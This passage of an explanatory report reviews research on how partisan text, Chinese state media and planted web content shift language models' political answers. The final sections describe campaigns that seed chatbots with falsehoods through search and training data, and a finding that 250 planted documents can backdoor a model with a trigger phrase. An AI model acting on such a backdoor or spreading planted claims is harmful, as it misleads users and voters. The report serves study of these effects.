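The second half of the study tested whether a political lean affects performance on practical tasks. The researchers trained the original RoBERTa and its four left- and right-leaning versions on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one of the two hate-speech tests, the partisan versions scored between 88.3 and 88.8 per cent, against 88.7 for the original. The misinformation scores differed more, from 86.0 per cent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit to 88.6 for the one trained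 on left-leaning news, against 88.8 for the original.

Detectors with similar overall scores can differ in how equally they treat groups, because the overall score is an average weighted by how often each group appears in the test. Suppose a test has 900 posts about one group and 100 about another. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups scores 90 per cent overall. A detector that is right 92 per cent of the time for the larger group and 72 per cent for the smaller also scores 90 per cent.

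The table shows how accurately each version judged posts about ten groups.

| Target of the posts | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Muslims | 90.0% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Jews | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Asian people | 91.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
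| Latino people | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Women | 86.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Christians | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Men | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| White people | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

The left-leaning versions did better for most minority groups, usually by one or two percentage points. Feng and colleagues also conclude that the right-leaning versions did better for dominant groups. That holds for white people, but for men the version trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst of the four.

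Although the right-leaning versions were less accurate, they did not necessarily miss more hate speech against minorities. For posts about Black people, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had a recall (the share of hateful posts it caught) of 87.4 per cent and a precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) of 76.4 per cent. The version trained on left-leaning news had a recall of 84.7 per cent and a precision of 82.4 per cent. About 30 per cent of the posts in the data are hateful, so out of 1,000 posts, the right-leaning version would miss 38 hateful ones and wrongly flag 81 harmless ones, while the left-leaning version would miss 46 and wrongly flag 54. A platform using the right-leaning version would therefore leave slightly less abuse online but remove more legitimate posts about Black people.

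Feng and colleagues broke the misinformation results down by news source. The version trained on left-leaning news averaged 91.2 per cent accuracy on items from five right-leaning outlets and 87.0 per cent on items from five left-leaning ones. Its accuracy was 96.3 per cent for National Review and 93.1 for Fox News, but 86.1 for the New York Times and 82.2 for the Guardian. The researchers report the opposite pattern for the right-leaning versions. In one example, the right-leaning versions missed a false claim by Trump about record crime, and the left-leaning ones missed one by Bernie Sanders about water prices.

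The precision figures only partly support that pattern. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit was more precise than the one trained on left-leaning news for CNN (95.9 against 90.7 per cent) and the New York Times (91.8 against 85.7), but it was also at least as precise for all five right-leaning outlets. Some of the samples were probably small. An accuracy of 96.3 per cent, for instance, could come from 26 correct answers out of 27.

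Two later studies gave models political views through instructions instead of training, and their results differ. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two larger models told to play left-wing or right-wing characters became more sensitive to hate speech against their character's side. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports that such characters made almost no difference when the posts combined text and images. Neither result shows what partisan training would do to a modern moderation model.

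Feng and colleagues also tried combining models with different leans into one detector. The combination scored 90.2 per cent on the first hate-speech test, compared with 88.8 for the best single partisan model, and 90.9 per cent on misinformation, compared with 88.6. Combining several models often improves accuracy even when they have no political differences. Testing whether political variety contributed to these gains would require comparing this group with an equally large group of models that share a lean.

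### When neutral text moves the score

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards and were never chatbots, so the size of their shifts is a poor guide to today's models. Another problem is that scores on the Political Compass Test also shift after training on neutral text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four politically charged datasets and four neutral ones, then ran the test 2,693 times with different prompts and settings. Neutral text shifted a model's score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political text did so in 24.

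This result means that a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that partisan text changed a model's politics, since almost any further training can move the score. A comparison between left-trained and right-trained copies is less affected, because both copies undergo the same disturbance from further training. Kamal and colleagues did not use a matched pair of left-wing and right-wing datasets, and their count of significant shifts does not show the direction of those shifts. The difference between the results for Feng's left and right corpora therefore remains informative, although each model's change from its starting score is less so.

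### Economics lessons and country music

Later experiments used larger models that write full answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. Anthropic's Claude wrote a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each question in dry academic prose, without naming parties or politicians. On the question of the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stressed the cost of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one stressed that wealth is concentrated at the top.

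The researchers had a language model rate answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on left-leaning economics moved the average rating by +0.17, and training on right-leaning economics moved it by −0.19. They also trained copies on 100 short answers about musical taste, in which one side preferred hip-hop and the other country. The table shows how some of the copies did on two questionnaires written and scored by people, the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat (a German voting advice application).

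| Training text | Economic score | Social score | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.4 | −8.1 | Greens |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.0 | −9.5 | Die Linke (left) |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.0 | −6.6 | Greens |
| Left-coded music | −9.6 | −8.8 | Die Linke |
| Right-coded music | 3.4 | 6.1 | AfD (far right) |

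The balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly further right on the compass than the right-leaning ones did. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics is right-leaning relative to a model that starts on the left. But much of the rightward movement may be a side effect of any fine-tuning. In their smaller experiment with Google's Gemma 3, right-leaning economics moved the model by −0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, balanced economics by −0.06, and scientific answers about food safety by −0.03. Such a side effect doesn't as easily explain the leftward shift of +0.09, and the gap between the left-trained and right-trained copies remains in both models.

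The team also trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers that think tanks had published. Text from the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation moved the average rating by −0.07, and text from two left-leaning institutes moved it by +0.11, so the effect does not depend on AI-written examples. The two sets differed in size and subject, so this comparison is less controlled than the one using the economics answers. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of everyday requests, about half of the leftward shift remained, but most of the rightward shift disappeared.

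Training a model on cultural preferences does not always give it the matching politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear lean. The music answers may have carried more political meaning than a choice of team does. For example, one right-coded answer recommended "real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy".

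### From one topic or language to another

This spread may occur because a model represents many political questions with the same internal parts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing copies of four models on six topics, including race, crime and the economy. For each topic, they looked for neurons, the small computing units in a model, whose activity differed most between the two copies. About 4 per cent of the neurons they examined differed on every topic.

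To test whether these general neurons affect the answers, the researchers recorded their activity in a right-wing copy of the model and inserted it into the original as it wrote. The original's answers then moved right on all the topics. Inserting the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly changed answers on that topic. When the researchers froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, the spread to other topics fell by only 20 per cent on average, so most of the spread must have occurred through other parts of the model.

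A political lean that a model learns in one language also appears in others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used statements from English-language party manifestos to train left-wing and right-wing versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For the left-wing versions, the preferred answers agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones.

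The researchers then tested the models on 239 European policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's opinions on the welfare state. Rightward shifts were larger than leftward ones, partly because both models had started on the left. In a smaller test with written summaries, the right-wing versions still mostly leaned left, though less than the others. The German results for GPT-4.1, which Graham and colleagues had trained in English, also fit this pattern.

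All five are Western languages with plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to Arabic or Swahili. Still, it suggests that a political imbalance in English text could affect users who never write in English. Later sections describe a similar experiment with Chinese state news and experiments with planted comments.

### How the dose changes the result

Real training data mixes both sides, so training on an all-left or all-right corpus tests only the extremes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture in steps of ten percentage points. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and rewrote some of them in 25 ways each. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures, from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones.

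They measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement = D/(D + R)

Here D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' majority answer, and R is the number on which it gives the Republicans'. Suppose 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic, D is 80, and R is 15. The model's agreement score is 80/95, or 0.84, so it exaggerates the imbalance in its training data by 0.14.

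All three models exaggerated the imbalance on the questions covered in training. A model that always gives its most likely answer would do this even if it had learned the proportions correctly, as in the earlier rent-control example. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so the models had learned more than the proportions in their data. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once one side supplied more than about 70 per cent of the answers.

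The researchers next tried to remove the lean. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought Llama 3.1 back to equal agreement when the new data was roughly balanced, whatever the model's starting point. Direct preference optimisation left much more of the old lean in place, and the most partisan versions reached equal agreement only when a clear majority of the new data came from the other side. Adding balanced text later may not undo an earlier imbalance.

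A political lean can also pass from one model to another through text that has no political content. Liu and colleagues had left-wing and right-wing models answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination, the smaller model trained on a left-wing model's answers was further left than the one trained on a right-wing model's answers. How much further depended on the models and the questions. A search for political documents would find nothing to remove from such a dataset.

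Repeatedly training a model on its own writing can also change its political lean. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), researchers started with tweets by US senators and repeatedly trained models on tweets that earlier models had written. The political lean of the original tweets affected how far the later ones drifted and in which direction. Neutral tweets tended to replace extreme ones on both sides.

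### The experiment still missing

All the experiments above start from a model already pretrained on a large corpus, and most then train it on political answers instead of ordinary documents. They show that one-sided text can shift a model, but not how much of a chatbot's political lean comes from the roughly two-to-one imbalance in its pretraining data, where political documents are scattered among recipes, product pages and code. Measuring that would require pretraining matched models from scratch on different political mixes.

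An experiment on partisan text could follow the design of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which pretrained four versions of a model with different amounts and kinds of writing about AI, then gave all four identical post-training. The versions trained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better after post-training. The political experiment could keep every non-political document the same and vary only the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, perhaps training three models at 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2. A fourth model trained without political documents would show what lean, if any, arises without them.

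The two sides' texts would also need to match in topic, length and source. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a difference in writing quality for a political one. They would also have to test each model before and after identical post-training, using real policy proposals and writing tasks as well as questionnaires.

The effect might be hard to detect. In the sample that Ceron and colleagues took from Dolma 3, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. Making the two shares equal while keeping their total the same would mean replacing about one document in 120. Two models trained on identical data can differ slightly by chance, so researchers would need to train several models on each mix to tell whether such a small change had affected the model's politics. Using small models would make this affordable, and developers already train sets of them to compare quality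 filters.

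## How does state-controlled media reach models and change their answers?

American chatbots give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and Chinese state-controlled news is a likely cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *State media control influences large language models*, a Nature paper that combines six studies. The first five trace Chinese state news from the web into training data and test for its effects on models' answers. The sixth tests for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

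State-coordinated media is news that a government scripts or selects for distribution. The researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it just to attack media they oppose. They used two collections. The first has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Both Communist Party and commercial newspapers printed them. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

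### State text in an open corpus

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open corpus in 167 languages that its makers built from Common Crawl. It contains about 189 million Chinese documents. To find copied text, they counted the five-word sequences that each document shared with the state articles. If no sequence appears twice in the same document, their measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(m × n)

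where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Suppose a state article has 400 sequences and a web page, padded with menus and advertisements, has 900. If they share 120, the similarity is 120/√(400 × 900) = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of them involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

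About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, matched state text. The same method matched only 0.13 per cent of the corpus to articles from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders, institutions or political subjects, the share matching state text was higher, between 3.3 and 24.0 per cent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall figure therefore understates how much a model's answers about Chinese politics could depend on state text.

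Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, and many of these passages were standard official phrases that had spread across the Chinese web. A developer who blocked every government and news site on the researchers' list would still keep about 88 per cent of the matching documents.

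A match shows only shared wording, so a critic who reprinted a long official passage to attack it could also produce one. But the two collections cover only part of what the state controls. Match rates were higher when the researchers searched for text from 7.2 million articles by Xinhua, the state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts of state television's nightly news.

### Flooding, censorship and free access

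A government can increase its share of a corpus by publishing more, removing what others publish, or keeping its own text free to read.

Flooding adds state text to the training data when a central office sends one script to many newspapers and other websites repeat the wording. Copies can survive deduplication when they appear on pages with other material. Censorship raises the share of state text without adding any, because a crawler cannot collect an article that censors have deleted or that its author was afraid to write. Free access also raises that share. State outlets do not depend on subscribers and often have no paywall, while many independent news sites charge readers or block AI crawlers.

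Suppose the web holds 100 articles about a country's leader, 20 from the state and 80 from independent writers. If the state publishes 20 more, its share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If censors instead delete 30 of the independent articles, the state's share rises to 29 per cent, and putting those 30 behind paywalls has the same effect on what a crawler can collect. If all three happen, and the censors and paywalls affect different articles, a crawler finds 40 state articles and 20 independent ones, a state share of 67 per cent.

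Free access to state media can also affect answers through web search. The American think tank FDD (2026) notes that chatbots with web search often send users to state media because it is free to read, unlike much of the prominent Western press. A chatbot could therefore cite state media even if its developer had removed that text from the training data.

### Have commercial models seen this text?

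Companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorised state text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state articles from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

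The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The researchers divided this number by the length of the longer text and counted any result below 0.4 as memorised. A 20-character ending could therefore differ in up to seven characters and still count as memorised.

The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. These percentages are not shares of the training data, because models can reproduce only a small part of the text they have seen, mostly text that appeared many times.

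Official language is formulaic, so a model might predict an ending that was not in its training data. To check this, the researchers searched a sample of CulturaX for every continuation of each opening. They found only one ending for 44 per cent of the ordinary phrases but for 6 per cent of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to predict. The models also completed some three-sentence passages that the researchers had drawn at random from widely printed scripted articles. Those results are hard to explain unless the models had trained on the articles or on copies of them.

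### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding those that resembled state text.

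The researchers saved a version of each copy of Llama 2 after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They fine-tuned these versions and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 instructions, almost all in English, then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the fine-tuned original.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but less often. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful, because both versions received the same amount of Chinese news on broadly similar subjects. However, the subjects were matched using categories as wide as "business and finance", so the two sets could still differ in what they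 reported.

The table summarises what the original and the fully trained versions answered to two of the questions.

| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country | Yes, and the government oversees them strictly |
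| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its political system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence results |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under Communist Party leadership | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The answers about autocracy follow the overall pattern, but those about elections do not. On elections, the version trained on unscripted state news was the most critical, and the one trained on general web text described China as a multi-party system, although a single party governs it. The percentages over all 144 questions are better evidence than either example, but they measure only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

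Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. English answers moved in the same direction, but less. Weeber and colleagues found almost equal shifts across five Western languages, perhaps because those languages share an alphabet and many tokens.

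One of Nature's referees objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training, in which state text is a small fraction of the data and sits among neutral and critical text. The researchers replied that state text is not a small fraction of Chinese text about leaders and institutions, but agreed that they could not reproduce commercial training. They added the articles late in the model's training, when new text tends to have more influence. They also used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

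The scripted news had a smaller effect when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. A company that puts more Chinese examples into its post-training might therefore weaken the influence of state text. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state news, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?" in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that judges could compare the two in one language without knowing which prompt had produced each.

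Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For 70 questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time on average. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had registered the questions and the design in advance, so they could not keep only the questions that gave the result they expected.

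They then extended the test to four models and 828 questions about six countries, and used language models to judge the answers. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no consistent difference for the United States or Britain.

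The next study used real people's questions, because few people ask a chatbot whether a named politician is a dictator. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers estimated that 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slant in an essay can reach readers who never see the prompt. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

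### Countries with less press freedom

China is an extreme case because it has a huge web and unusually strict media control. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. Text in Turkmen, for example, comes mostly from Turkmenistan, unlike text in Spanish, which comes from many countries with different media laws. The researchers put about 134 questions on each country to the same four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

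In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the national one. The pattern was similar with other measures of media freedom, and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language.

Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, form of government and how much text they put online. A model that writes a language poorly might, for instance, give bland, positive answers. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. Answers about the United States did not become more favourable as press freedom fell, so general politeness in certain languages does not explain the pattern. Answers about China did become somewhat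 more favourable in the languages of less free countries, which could reflect Chinese influence on those countries' media or similar views among their governments.

The researchers expect a state's influence to be greatest when it publishes a lot, uses consistent phrases and works in a language that few people outside the country write. They examined the last condition using childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish without any political aim. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local schedule if few people elsewhere spoke the country's language. It gave the local schedule an estimated 8 per cent of the time for a country with 60 per cent of its language's speakers, and 17 per cent of the time for one with 98 per cent. Official text can therefore affect a model's answers even when nobody intends it to, though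 most of these answers still did not match the local schedule.

### Results from newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The team has since repeated three of the studies on models that were current in spring 2026, although newer versions have replaced several of those. For *Model Audit*, they asked nine models the 828 questions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave answers that were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

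The new test also handled refusals better. In the original test, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so a model that refused more often in English would have looked more favourable in Chinese. This time the researchers dropped every question that a model had refused in either language. This removed almost a quarter of Gemini's questions, so its result covers a narrower set.

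The relationship with press freedom also remained in the newer models. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable these models are in that country's own language. The correlation is very strong, but it describes country averages and does not predict individual answers.

Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state phrases than older models do. The size of that increase is uncertain because, according to *Memorization Evidence*, the team gave the newer models different instructions and allowed them longer answers, but kept the older models' original results. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and it still shows that the models complete state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

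A small gap between languages does not mean that a model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was more favourable in Chinese only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. For *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore compared different models' answers in the same language. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength s and estimates the probability that competitor i beats competitor j as

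P(i beats j) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the strength of the average competitor, so it would give the more favourable answer about China in about 98 per cent of comparisons. The Chinese government regulates DeepSeek directly, so training data may not be the main reason. American companies are outside that control, so the gap in their models is better evidence about the influence of web text.

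### Other explanations for the language gap

The gap disappears in countries with a free press, and Chinese answers also favour Russia and North Korea. People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language whether or not a state controls the press, but that alone would not explain either pattern. Many Chinese writers may sincerely admire their government, but no one can cleanly separate their views from the state's influence, because the state censors their critics and helps to form their opinions.

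Comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese would help test whether state news from the mainland makes American models more favourable to Beijing, because Taiwan uses traditional characters and has a much freer press. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes 1,200 questions suitable for this test, in both scripts and in English. If the models were equally favourable to Beijing in both scripts, mainland state news would be a less convincing explanation, although some of its influence could still spread through shared tokens.

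Biased judges are a less likely explanation. The original tests used a judge from the same company as the model being tested (GPT-4o for OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus for Anthropic's). But human judges found the same gap in GPT-3.5, and correcting the model judges' results with human labels changed those results little. Most of the newer results also come from a panel of six judges from different developers.

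Post-training is harder to rule out. Companies may use more English than Chinese examples to teach a model caution about political leaders, which could make its English answers more critical even if the pretraining text were equally favourable in both languages. The weaker effect after Chinese fine-tuning in the Llama experiment suggests that the language of post-training matters. Rules against sensitive answers can also work differently across languages. An earlier study that the Nature referee cited found that chatbots differed in how often they withheld political information in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

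Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six. The evidence is strong that Chinese state text is in the training data and that such text can make a model more favourable to the government. It is not known how much of the gap in commercial chatbots this text causes. As with partisan text, finding out would require pretraining matched models from scratch, one with the state-matching documents and one with other Chinese documents on the same subjects.

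## What happens when false claims and bot posts enter the training data?

Text planted on the web can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A crawler may collect it for a training corpus, or the chatbot may find it with a web search while answering a question. Most documented cases of chatbots repeating planted political falsehoods probably involved search. Experiments on small models show that planted text in the training data can also affect what a model writes, although most of the effect disappears after post-training.

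### Training and live search

A false article can influence a model through training only if it gets through the extraction, filtering and deduplication applied to every crawled page. It is then one document among billions. Any effect appears months later, in the next model, and the developer cannot undo it by deleting the article.

False claims can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through search than through training. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from a few of the results into the model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on that text. A false article may then be one of five pages in the prompt instead of one of billions in the training data. It can affect answers within hours of publication, and it stops doing so once the search engine no longer returns it.

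Timing often shows whether an AI tool learned a false claim in training or found it online. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November. Two weeks is too short to collect text about a video, train a model on it and release the model, so the tools almost certainly found the claims online.

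Chatbots used to tell users that they could not discuss events after the date their training ended. An analyst at the ratings company NewsGuard told the Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer that almost all the leading chatbots now search the web, including social media.

NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). In 2024, the chatbots therefore repeated false claims on 26 per cent of the questions they answered (18 of every 69). If they would have repeated false claims at the same rate on the questions they declined, the end of refusals accounts for about half of the increase.

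### The Pravda network

The best-known case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. A French government agency, VIGINUM, exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated group of more than 190 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that later investigations counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed to flood training data rather than reach human readers, a tactic some researchers call "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) likewise describes chatbots as the network's real target.

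In March 2025, NewsGuard announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. In NewsGuard's audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The Daily Declaration (2025) describes one of the questions, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's social media platform, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots said the ban was real, and one of them cited three articles from a Pravda site.

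Those citations suggest the chatbot found the articles through search. "Infected" implies a lasting change inside the model, but an audit of chatbots that can search the web does not show whether any model had trained on the network's articles. To separate the effects of search from those of training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search turned off, or ask about claims too recent to be in the training data.

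A later NewsGuard audit points to the same conclusion. In 2026, the company asked Anthropic's Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods, wording its questions as ordinary users would. Claude repeated the falsehoods 15 per cent of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time.

The results also depend on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard includes leading questions, which assume that the falsehood is true, and requests that a propagandist might make. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a test of the conditions in which the stakes are highest. People asking ordinary questions would therefore probably see fewer falsehoods than the 33 per cent figure suggests. The company also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will give different results, partly because chatbots begin to cite fact-checks as these appear.

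A joint test with the American broadcaster NPR, described in its article *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out the propagandist's requests. The testers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and put them to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

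NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Search engines failed in this way more often than chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood at all. By that standard, people who switched from search engines to chatbots would see fewer unchallenged falsehoods. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. All the questions were in English, and the chatbots might have done worse in other languages. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

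Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found failure rates similar to NewsGuard's. Wack's research also suggests that chatbots give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is often called a data void. The Truth Social story is an example, because newspapers rarely report that a government has not banned something. A propagandist can exploit such a gap without changing the model, by publishing a page that a search will find.

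None of this rules out an effect through training. Common Crawl adds tens of billions of pages a year, so even if it had collected every article that Pravda published in 2024, they would have made up at most about 0.01 per cent of that year's pages before filtering. But a source with a small share of the whole corpus can have a large share of the text on particular subjects, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state text. Searching an open corpus for the Pravda network's articles, as they did for state news, would show directly whether the same is true of Pravda. The developers of TildeOpen have excluded the network's sites from their training data.

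### Election sites that chatbots cite

In an American example from the 2026 midterm elections, NPR's Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), ten of the sites each promoted one Democrat in a close race, and ChatGPT cited at least one of their articles in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test.

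One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon.

One man built another site, the Ballot Brief, with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests. This change is more likely to have come from new search results than from new training.

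These figures count citations, which don't necessarily make an answer slanted, because a chatbot can link to a partisan site for a polling date or a candidate's age. In the Princeton audit of the same elections, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright. The Beacon example suggests a subtler effect, in which the candidate with the most pages on a subject appears to have the most detailed policy. Local races are especially vulnerable to this because few other sources cover them.

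### How many documents does it take?

If such pages do enter a training corpus, their effect depends on what they are meant to change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its corpus. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker intended, such as writing nonsense.

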